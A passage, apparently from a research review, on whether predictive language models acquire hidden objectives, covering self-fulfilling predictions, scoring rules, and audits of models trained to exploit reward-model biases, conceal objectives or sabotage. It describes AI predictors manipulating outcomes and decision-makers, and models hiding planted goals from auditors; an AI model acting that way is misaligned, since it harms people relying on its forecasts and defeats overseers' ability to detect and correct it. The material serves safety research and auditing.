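Planning ahead can be part of predicting accurately. Suppose writers follow a certain sentence with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 20% and "a clerk" 10%. The correct probability for "an" is 0.7, so an accurate predictor has to take the possible nouns into account before it predicts the article.

A model that favours easy predictions might raise this probability, because only "accountant" follows "an", while two nouns can follow "a". As with the song in the earlier example, this could help later predictions only in text that the model writes itself. On training text it only increases the loss, so gradient descent pushes the probability back towards 0.7.

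The architecture also lets the model read its earlier hidden states at later tokens, but not the probabilities it gave to words that didn't appear. Losses on later tokens can therefore improve what the model stores, but training doesn't reward shifting probability towards words that would make the text easier to predict.

Storing information may still make the current prediction slightly worse, by about 0.02 nats in GPT-2. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* accepts this, but reports that the resulting errors don't appear to serve a goal and calls for more detailed testing. One test would be to train an ordinary model and a myopic model on the same text and compare their errors. If the ordinary model's errors favored words that lead to predictable passages more than the myopic model's did, pre-caching might be responsible.

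Planning provides part of what a harmful tilt would need. A model that already represents the likely noun while it chooses an article would need fewer changes to start choosing articles that make the noun easier to predict, but training would have to reward those choices.

### When training rewards earlier outputs

Ordinary training uses teacher forcing, so the model always continues from the real text. Even if it gave "an" too low a probability, it sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may increase that pressure, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

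Training can favour a bias towards easier predictions only if it gives earlier outputs credit for later results and those outputs can change what the model predicts later. Few training methods clearly meet both conditions.

| Training | Do earlier outputs get credit? | Can they change what the model has to predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on fixed text | No | No |
| Rewards for reasoning before predicting a token of fixed text | Yes | No |
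| Rewards for researching and forecasting events that are already over | Yes | No |
| Rewards for researching and forecasting future events | Yes | Sometimes |
| Rewards for predicting text that the model writes itself | Yes | Yes |

Adding a model's own writing to its training data doesn't by itself create an incentive to help its later predictions, because text already in the dataset is as fixed as any other. What the model writes now may affect later datasets, but plain gradient descent updates don't reflect that effect, just as they didn't in the supervised test. A developer could bring the incentive back by repeatedly keeping the version of the model with the lowest loss on its own writing.

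porby raises a different concern about training on a model's own writing. A generated passage may be unlike anything else in the dataset, so there may be no real text to correct whatever the model learns from it.

Reinforcement learning on whole texts does give earlier words credit for later results. In a basic version, when a text earns a high reward, training makes every token in it more likely, including those in the first line. If the reward were the model's accuracy in predicting its own text, the model in the example would learn to write "an" more often and would probably end up writing "an accountant" every time.

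### Reasoning before each prediction

Since 2025, researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train models on ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a model reason in writing before it predicts the next token of a text. The model makes eight attempts at each prediction. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if it matches the real text and 0 otherwise, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely.

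Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well about mathematics problems but poorly about the next token. On the easiest of three sets of test positions, it was right 41.6% of the time when it predicted directly but only 3.3% of the time when it reasoned first. The new training raised its accuracy after reasoning to 45.1%, so the model had learned to write many tokens to improve one later prediction.

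This is the clearest case here of training that teaches a model to help its later predictions. It doesn't teach the model to make the text easier to predict, because the real next token is fixed before the reasoning starts. The results don't show whether the model has acquired a general aim of predicting well or only useful habits of reasoning. A model with such an aim might pursue it differently where it could influence the text.

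The reward also no longer favours accurate probabilities. If the next token is "an" 70% of the time and "a" 30%, a model that answers in those proportions is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always answers "an" is right 70% of the time. Training therefore favours the most common answer, much as a low sampling temperature does.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that depends on probabilities instead:

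ln (probability of the real token after reasoning) − ln (probability without reasoning).

If reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. On average, the reward equals the amount by which the reasoning reduces log loss. The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while continued ordinary training on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9.

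Training with this reward shouldn't teach a model to predict badly when it doesn't reason. The method samples several attempts at the same prediction and rewards each one only for beating their average. The probability without reasoning is the same for every attempt, so it cancels out. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also take that probability from a slowly updated copy of the model, partly to discourage the model from lowering it to increase the reward. A developer who selected finished models by how much they gained from reasoning could still favour models that predict badly without it.

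### Training forecasters by reward

Other researchers reward models for forecasting real events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market. The model matched or exceeded the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, and was much better calibrated.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to the search for evidence. The model looks for information itself before it forecasts, and its reward is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Training improved the model's calibration by 30 to 40% and reduced its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Its final score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's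 0.256 (lower is better).

As in reinforcement pre-training, the model learns to take earlier actions that improve a later prediction. But the questions came from more than 2,100 markets that had already resolved, and filters removed information published after each question's cutoff date. The model's searches could therefore change its forecasts but not the events it was forecasting.

Outcome-based rewards can also distort forecasts without giving the model a goal. The review *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts may drift towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the training questions. This would probably happen because the model begins to remember the answers, and 0% or 100% is the best forecast for an outcome it already knows. Afifi and colleagues went through their questions only once. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting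 and Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that rewarding a forecast against a single outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that only justifies that outcome. A tester could mistake the resulting overconfidence for a preference for predictable events.

The same survey describes FutureWorld, a system in which a model researches questions that are still open and is rewarded once they resolve. If the model can only read, this is still close to training on past events. But if it can also publish, trade or send messages, it could increase its reward by making an event easier to predict. A well-calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance of happening and about 0.05 for one with a 95% chance, so a model that raised the chance from 50% to 95% would get a better expected score without becoming better at forecasting.

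## When a prediction changes what it predicts

Log loss rewards honest probabilities only if a prediction doesn't affect what it predicts, and many public predictions do. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, one forecast put the possible number of cases at 1.4 million by early 2015. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the forecast helped trigger the international response that kept the number far lower.

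Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this phenomenon in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to "performative utterance", a philosophical term for a statement that does something by being said, such as a promise. The problem is much older. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some predictions can still be accurate after publication. At least one such prediction, called a fixed point, exists whenever the real probability changes continuously with the announced one.

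### A predicted bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, so announcing a probability p changes the real probability to

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The subtracted term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The predictor's expected score is minus its expected log loss:

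f(p) ln p + [1 − f(p)] ln(1 − p).

Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better.

| Announced probability | Real probability after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.086 | −0.301 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.325 |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | −0.252 |
| 0.99 | 0.943 | −0.271 |

A predictor that maximises its score announces a probability of about 0.97 for a run, and this causes a run with a probability of about 0.94. The predictor therefore makes a disaster nearly certain and also overstates its probability.

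This happens because the entropy of the outcome, which is fixed in ordinary prediction, here depends on the announcement. Raising the announcement from 0.9 to 0.973 makes a run more certain, which lowers the entropy from 0.325 to 0.234 nats. The overstatement adds only 0.018 nats of excess loss, so the total loss falls by 0.073 nats.

Announcing 0.1 would be much better for the bank's customers than announcing 0.9, but both get the same score because the score depends on how predictable the outcome is, not on whether it is good.

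### Why ordinary training ignores the influence

Suppose a developer publishes the model's prediction, sees whether a run follows, adjusts the model by gradient descent on log loss, and repeats this many times. As in the supervised test by Krueger and colleagues, the gradient leaves out the effect of the prediction on the outcome. On average, the adjustment to p is proportional to

[f(p) − p] / [p(1 − p)],

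so it moves p towards the real probability that the last announcement produced.

If the model starts at p = 0.55, the real probability is 0.538, so training lowers p. This lowers the real probability further, and the process continues until p reaches 0.1. If the model starts at p = 0.65, the real probability is 0.660, so training raises p to 0.9.

On average, training doesn't push a model that starts at exactly 0.6 in either direction, but the model won't stay there. The slope of f at 0.6 is 1.225, so an announcement one percentage point above 0.6 raises the real probability by about 1.2 points, and training then moves p further from 0.6. At 0.1 and 0.9 the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so the real probability moves less than the announcement does, and training moves p back.

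In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe this kind of training as having a stop-gradient, meaning the calculation treats the model's effect on the world as a constant. They argue that a model trained on historical data may also learn to treat its effect as a constant, because using its influence wouldn't help on data it can't change. If such a model later makes a prediction that affects the world, and takes that effect into account, it can settle only at a fixed point.

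This makes the model's predictions accurate, and the model doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. But the starting point determines whether the bank probably survives or probably fails. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that a model could optimise something different when it makes new kinds of prediction, even if its training gave it the right incentives.

Some other training methods do reward a model for influencing what it predicts. Policy gradients, a common form of reinforcement learning, try out different outputs and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Announcing 0.97 scores higher on average than announcing 0.9, so training would favour it. The earlier experiments that rewarded forecasters avoided this problem by using past events. Choosing training settings by their total loss can also reward influence, as can the population-based selection that Krueger and colleagues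 tested.

### When no single prediction is accurate

If people's response to a prediction jumps at some threshold, there may be no fixed point. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any prediction up to 70% is therefore too low, and any higher prediction is too high, so gradient descent keeps crossing the threshold. The prediction with the best score is exactly 70%, the closest to 90% that doesn't lead to extra care, and it causes the most deaths.

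Perdomo proves that a predictor can always be accurate in a weaker sense if it may choose its predictions partly at random. In the hospital, it could predict 70% for five patients out of seven and very slightly more for the other two. The average risk would be (5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2)/7, or 0.7, which matches the predictions. But Perdomo emphasises that an accurate prediction can still be undesirable, and here five of the seven patients would go without care that would greatly reduce their risk.

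### Exaggeration as evidence

The difference between the two kinds of predictor suggests a test. Setting the derivative of the expected log score to zero gives the error of a predictor that makes the best use of its influence:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × p(1 − p) × ln[p/(1 − p)].

Here f′(p) is the slope of f, which measures how much a small change in the announcement changes the real probability. At 0.973 the slope is about 0.375, and the formula gives an overstatement of 0.036, as in the table.

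If a predictor announces 97% and the announcement makes the real probability 94%, the predictor is behaving as if it takes its influence into account. Announcing 90% is not evidence of this, because ordinary training can also produce that answer.

Exaggeration could also be ordinary overconfidence, so the tester needs controls. One is to ask comparable questions after telling the model, truthfully, that nobody will act on its answers. Exaggeration that comes from using influence should then disappear. Another is to use a self-defeating prediction, where announcing a higher probability makes the event less likely. The slope is then negative, so a score-maximising predictor should understate a probability above one half. An overconfident predictor would overstate it in both tests.

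A predictor at a fixed point may still have a hidden objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that even a purely predictive AI might be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. Since 0.1 and 0.9 have the same score, the predictor could favor bank runs without lowering its score. Checking its calibration wouldn't reveal the preference either. Perdomo points out that when predictions match the outcomes they cause, the data look as if the predictor had no influence.

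A tester could look for such a preference by training the model from many starting points. Ordinary training should lead to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6, except when a model that starts near 0.6 crosses it by chance. If models that started at 0.2 regularly ended at 0.9, something other than ordinary training would have to explain it.

The exaggeration test doesn't work in the earlier case where a model predicts whether its own next word will be "yes", because there f(p) = p and every prediction is accurate. A model that maximised its score would move to 0 or 1, where its loss is zero, instead of staying at 0.5, where its loss is 0.693 nats. But certainty would be only weak evidence of a prediction objective, since random drift during training could also produce it.

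### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the bank is not an unusual case. For any strictly proper scoring rule, some situations have only one fixed point, yet a different prediction scores better. They also prove that if the function f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, then with probability 1, no optimal prediction that gives every outcome some chance is a fixed point. The formula for log loss shows why, since the error is zero only if the slope is exactly zero or p is exactly 0.5.

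The size of the error depends on the strength of the influence. Their general bound is

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ × ‖g(p)‖ / γ.

Here p is the whole list of predicted probabilities, and ‖Df(p)‖ measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. An accurate prediction's score depends on how certain the outcome is, and g(p) is the rate at which that score changes with p. γ measures how sharply the scoring rule penalises small errors. The bound is therefore tightest when the influence is weak and the rule gives little extra reward for certainty but penalises small errors sharply.

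For a yes-or-no prediction under the Brier score, this becomes

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|,

where L is the steepest slope of f, ignoring its sign. If L is 0.2, a prediction of 90% can be wrong by at most eight percentage points.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear influence. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring prediction was on average 0.10 from the real probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point.

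For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes by penalising mistakes exponentially more as p rises. If the penalty for a small error is proportional to exp(Kp), the error of an optimal prediction is f′(p)/K. When f′(p) can be as large as 1, keeping the error within one percentage point requires K to be at least 100. With K = 100, the penalty for a small error near 2/3 is exp(100/6), or about 17 million, times the penalty for the same error near 1/2, so a model trained with this rule might learn very little about probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has penalties that vary exponentially. These rules also still favour some fixed points over others.

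With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f whose influence is within a given limit. When the influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to it. The case of three or more outcomes is the relevant one for language models, which choose among thousands of possible tokens.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* describes a forecasting system built to be as accurate as possible. People buy shares and vote based on its forecasts, so the forecasts start to shape events. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes passages in which the narrator worries that the system will favour horrible outcomes simply because they are reliable. Later in the story, part of the network turns out to think strategically. Training keeps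 this part because it provides useful information, and it uses some of its influence over the outputs for purposes other than accuracy.

The bank example supports the narrator's worry about a system that maximises its score, but ordinary training on observed outcomes doesn't produce that behaviour. Neither calculation gives a reason to expect a strategic process to form inside the network. That part of the story is closer to porby's mesa-optimiser and depends on the same assumptions.

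*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes several ways for a predictor to reach a fixed point without any self-awareness. It is a follow-up to *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, in which John_Maxwell (2019) discussed in detail predictors that do and don't model themselves.

A predictor can arrive at a forecast that stays accurate once published by believing that some other predictor is always right. Suppose system A forecasts the news by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it is plausible. A knows that the newspaper will publish a forecast from system B, which has an excellent record. In the first draft, B announces a 30% chance of a run, which would make the real chance about 25%. Such an error would be out of keeping with B's record, so A changes B's forecast to 25%, but this lowers the real chance again. The revisions end when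 B announces 10%, because the real chance is then also 10%. In the comments, John_Maxwell accepts that this might not always happen, because correcting one part of a story can make another part less plausible.

Repeated use can also lead to a fixed point. If people keep asking a predictor the same question, and each answer takes account of their reaction to the previous one, the answers may converge. Two systems that have no information about themselves could also reach a fixed point together if each receives the other's predictions.

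A predictor can reach a fixed point in any of these ways without having a goal, which is another reason not to treat a self-fulfilling prophecy as evidence of a hidden objective.

### Asking what would happen otherwise

The same post suggests asking what would happen if everyone ignored the answer, a safeguard similar to one proposed for Scientist AI. The user could then ask what would happen after particular actions.

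Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the first question describes a situation the user isn't in. If the chance of a run is 30% when nobody sees a forecast, publishing that figure lowers it to about 25%, so the answer is wrong once people read it. The 30% figure could still be useful as a baseline, but not as a forecast.

Heitzig proposes requiring the predictor to report a set of probabilities instead, specifically the smallest set that remains correct even if readers narrow it down and act on part of it. A fixed rule determines the set, so the predictor has no choice to make. Under an assumption about how people respond, the answer to a simple question is an interval from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated questions would reach. For the bank, this would be 10% to 30%.

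The interval leaves out the fixed points at 60% and 90%. Heitzig also gives a version that includes every fixed point, but for the bank it would have to cover everything from 10% to 90%, so readers would learn very little from it. Both versions require the predictor to estimate how people would react to each possible answer. Training the predictor to report sets is also difficult, because proper scoring rules are poorly suited to them.

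### Auditing the predictor

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers a penalty for misreporting. Chan defines an honest report as the probability the event had before any prediction was made. That probability isn't always a fixed point.

Suppose the original probability is 0.7 and the announcement moves it a quarter of the way towards the announced figure. Under the Brier score, the best announcement is 0.8, which raises the real probability to 0.725. If an audit adds an expected penalty of twice the squared difference between the announcement and 0.7, the best announcement falls to 0.72. A larger penalty would bring it closer to 0.7. But in the two models of influence that Chan studies, no penalty of this kind completely removes the incentive for any strictly proper scoring rule, unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

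Chan proposes paying the predictor the same amount whatever happens and relying entirely on the audit. Honesty is then optimal because misreporting can only increase the penalty. This might work for a human expert with a salary, but Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The chance of failing an audit also has to depend on the original probability, and an auditor who could estimate that probability well would have less need for the predictor.

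### Competition between predictors

Hudson starts with separate predictions about the results of each action. If a prediction affects the world only by changing what a decision-maker does, it can't change the result of a given action. But the predictor can still influence which action the decision-maker chooses.

In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action has a 50% chance of a good result and another has a 25% chance. An honest predictor leads the decision-maker to choose the first, and its expected log score is −0.693. If the predictor falsely claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the second. The predictor's expected score then rises to −0.562, because the second action's result is easier to predict. The decision-maker never tries the first action, and so never discovers that the claim was false.

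Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and give each its own score minus the other's. Making the result more predictable no longer helps a predictor, because it raises both scores equally. The decision-maker also uses the more favourable prediction for each action. If one predictor claims 20% for the first action and the other honestly reports 50%, the decision-maker chooses the first action. The honest predictor then scores −0.693 and the other −0.916, so the honest predictor wins by 0.223.

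Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where neither predictor can gain by changing its report alone, the decision-maker chooses the best action. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

Hudson also tested the method in a toy environment, where networks predicted the results of eight possible actions and a simulated decision-maker chose among them. The training deliberately included the effect of predictions on the decision. With ordinary scoring, the networks predicted the chosen action more accurately but became less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results continued to improve. A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision.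 Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced the manipulation faster than removing the reward for it did.

The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. The basic method also gives them little reason to be accurate about actions that nobody takes, although some randomness in the choice can help. The actions also have to be specific. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor could still influence what they order. More detail means more actions to compare, but Hudson shows that repeatedly halving the list keeps the work manageable. A thousand actions would need about ten comparisons.

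### Evidence from people and language models

Recent experiments show that AI predictions can influence people even when the predictor has no objective of doing so. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people completed the same choice task five times. After each round, they saw an AI's prediction, their own choice and the outcome. The AI's method of prediction never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants changed their behaviour to match its predictions more often. A developer who looked only at accuracy might think the predictor had improved.

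Language models can also make predictions self-fulfilling in a different way, by learning from what people write about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. More text about bad behaviour made the models behave worse, while more text about good behaviour reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Here people's descriptions influenced the models, so the results don't show that a model will use its own predictions to influence people.

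No one appears to have directly tested whether language models exploit their influence to make their predictions more accurate. The bank example could be used as a test by simulating readers who respond according to f. A copy of the model trained by gradient descent on log loss should settle near 10% or 90%. A copy trained by reinforcement learning on its score should move towards 97%, or towards the smaller peak near 5.5% if it starts low and explores too little. The most informative copy would be trained only on fixed text and then told how the readers respond. If it announced 97% without any reward for doing so, and the controls ruled out overconfidence, this would be evidence that it had learned to pursue accuracy by changing the outcome.

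## What searches in language models have found

Researchers have looked for objectives in real language models, mostly ones trained further after learning to predict. In many of these experiments, the researchers had put the objective there themselves.

| Search | What it could find | Access needed | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering a reward from behaviour | Rewards that separate a model's text from an earlier version's text | Outputs from before and after the further training | Small models after reinforcement learning |
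| Auditing for a planted objective | Whatever the auditor thinks of checking | Conversation with the model, sometimes its internals | Assistants with extra training to plant the objective |
| Fitting utilities to stated choices | A ranking of outcomes on a fixed list | Answers to questions with two options | Open and proprietary language models |
| Changing beliefs about the grader | One candidate, pleasing the grader | Permission to fine-tune the model | Models trained with reinforcement learning |

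### Recovering a known reward

One way to check inverse reinforcement learning is to train a model on a known reward and then try to recover that reward from the model's behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues did this with two small Pythia models in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier supplying the true reward. They then fitted a new reward function to pairs of texts so that it scored text typical of a model after this training higher than text typical of the model before it.

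The recovered rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter model. The true reward scored slightly lower, so this accuracy measures agreement with human labels rather than how closely the recovered rewards match the true one.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train the models again. In the smaller model, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward and to 6.7% with the true reward. In the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to only 22.3% with the recovered reward and 22.2% with the true reward, so the small difference between the two results is a weak test of the recovered reward.

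Pairing each non-toxic text with a toxic one also helped the method a lot, because it directed the search at toxicity from the start. Even with this help, the search did not identify a unique reward. Eight versions of the reward from a single fitting run classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this ambiguity by giving extra weight to "failures", pairs of continuations that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. For each of several small models, they collected 20,000 pairs, each with one continuation from before reinforcement learning and one from after, and treated the later one as better.

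They also directly measured the distance between the recovered and true rewards, after shifting and rescaling both sets of scores. The distance is 0 if the two then match exactly and 2 if they are exact opposites. The table gives their results for Pythia-410M. A higher F1 score means the reward classifies text better.

| Method | F1 score | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
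| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels, maximum margin | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels, maximum entropy | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failures found without labels, maximum margin | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Failures found without labels, maximum entropy | 0.802 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's text, the version without labels had the smallest distance from the reward that had shaped the model, but in these figures it has the largest. That version also classified text best. As a rough guide, if both sets of scores were normally distributed, a distance of 0.69 would mean a correlation of about 0.76, and 0.85 about 0.64.

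Patel and colleagues prove that their extra constraints leave fewer rewards that fit the data. But the smaller set may exclude the true reward, because the method requires a clear difference between two texts that the true reward might rate almost equally. The version without labels matters most in a search for hidden objectives, because testers have labels only for objectives they already suspect.

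Neither study tested a pure predictor, and the method is hard to apply to one because it infers the reward from what changed between two versions of a model. A base model has no comparable earlier version. Comparing its writing with real text instead would only produce the detector of machine-written text described earlier.

### Audits of models with a planted objective

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants an objective in a model and another group tries to find it. The best-known example comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. Their model exploited flaws in reward models, the systems that score an assistant's answers during training, and hid that it was doing so.

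Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight assistant, in three stages:

1. They trained it to predict synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, leaving out five biases as a test.
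3. They trained it not to reveal the objective under questioning.

The finished model also exploited the biases that were left out of the second stage and described only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a set of specific behaviors.

Three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found the objective. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with tools for conversation, data analysis and examining the model's internals succeeded in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

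The original audit used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. This autoencoder benefited from having been trained on the synthetic documents. The replication used an autoencoder that had not been trained on them, and still found a feature that became active both when the model exploited various biases and when it read the documents describing those biases. In the unmodified Llama model, however, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. No team searched the replicated model without knowing the answer, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's importance.

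Questioning the replicated model was much less useful. Before the third stage, the researchers could expose the objective by having the model write the user's next message or continue a description of "the assistant". After that stage, both methods almost always failed, although Marks and colleagues had reported success in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively.

Testing a tool on a single model gives only limited evidence that it works. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of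 them was right. This standard is generous, because an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which guess to believe.

With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another AI to write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents. Among those with the weaker training against confession, success reached 87%. The investigator never received the documents, but the tool probably worked by prompting the models to reproduce something like them.

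Tools that examine a model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confession. Across all tools, the success rate averaged 51% for the easiest group and 22% for the hardest.

Where the investigator looked also affected what it found. One tool gave it transcripts from a standard set of scenarios, many of them about sabotage. With this tool, the investigator identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without it, but identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. It often used its questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation.

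A useful audit should also avoid flagging harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Flipping a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 tries on average. However, the three saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

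These success rates measure how well a tool finds the kind of objective that researchers planted, not how often ordinary training produces one. Natural objectives may also be harder to find. The AuditBench paper notes that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal representations, while an objective that develops during a long training run might be spread more widely.

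Some of the planted behaviours may not be objectives of the model in porby's sense. The AuditBench documents describe a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and the models are given a prompt identifying them as PRISM-4. A predictor with no goal of its own could show the same behaviour by continuing the text as that character would.

### Utilities fitted to stated choices

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two events at a time, in both orders, and asked which they would prefer. They then gave each event an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the following formula matched the answers as closely as possible:

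probability of choosing x over y = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two events have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 73% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some models value AIs above people.

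Later work confirms the consistency. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the answers of seven newer models in four subject areas, and these utilities correctly predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting. But the paper reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of question, a forced choice between two options, is sensitive to wording and generalises poorly.

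These utilities could also fit a predictor that has no preferences of its own, which makes it harder to read them as hidden objectives. Suppose the people who wrote the training data value events in the way the formula assumes, with differences from person to person. A perfect predictor of their answers would then choose x over y with exactly the probability in the formula. Larger models are also better predictors, so we would expect consistency to rise with size whether the utilities reflect the model's own preferences or only its predictions of what people would answer.

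The preference for AIs over people is harder to explain as a copy of what most people would say, but it might be a prediction of what an AI character would say. Repeating the questions while asking the model to write as different people could help test this. If the ranking changed with the character, that would suggest prediction. If it stayed the same, it would be closer to the unconditional preferences that porby worries about.

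### Testing for a wish to please the grader

The most thorough of these searches, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026), tested a single plausible objective, pleasing the grader. A model with this objective behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

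Simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt was unreliable, because models sometimes recognised the statement as a test and chose the answer that they thought would look good. The researchers therefore used fine-tuning to teach the belief:

1. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In these, the grader rewards one way of writing code and another authority prefers the opposite. For instance, the grader might reward single quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones.
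2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, about 20 million tokens in total, with equal amounts about each authority.
3. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

The documents describe only what each authority wants. If they had also described AI models writing code in a certain style, the copies might simply have imitated those models.

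An earlier version of the test taught only one preference at a time. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that it believed EU law required, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law. Swapping the preferences prevents this kind of inference by putting the two authorities in direct conflict.

If a is how often the first copy uses the style that its grader rewards, and b is how often the second copy uses that same style when its grader rewards the opposite, the result is

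ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[b/(1 − b)].

For example, rates of 80% and 40% give a gap of 1.79. A positive gap means the grader has more influence than the other authority, and zero means they have equal influence.

#### Checking the test

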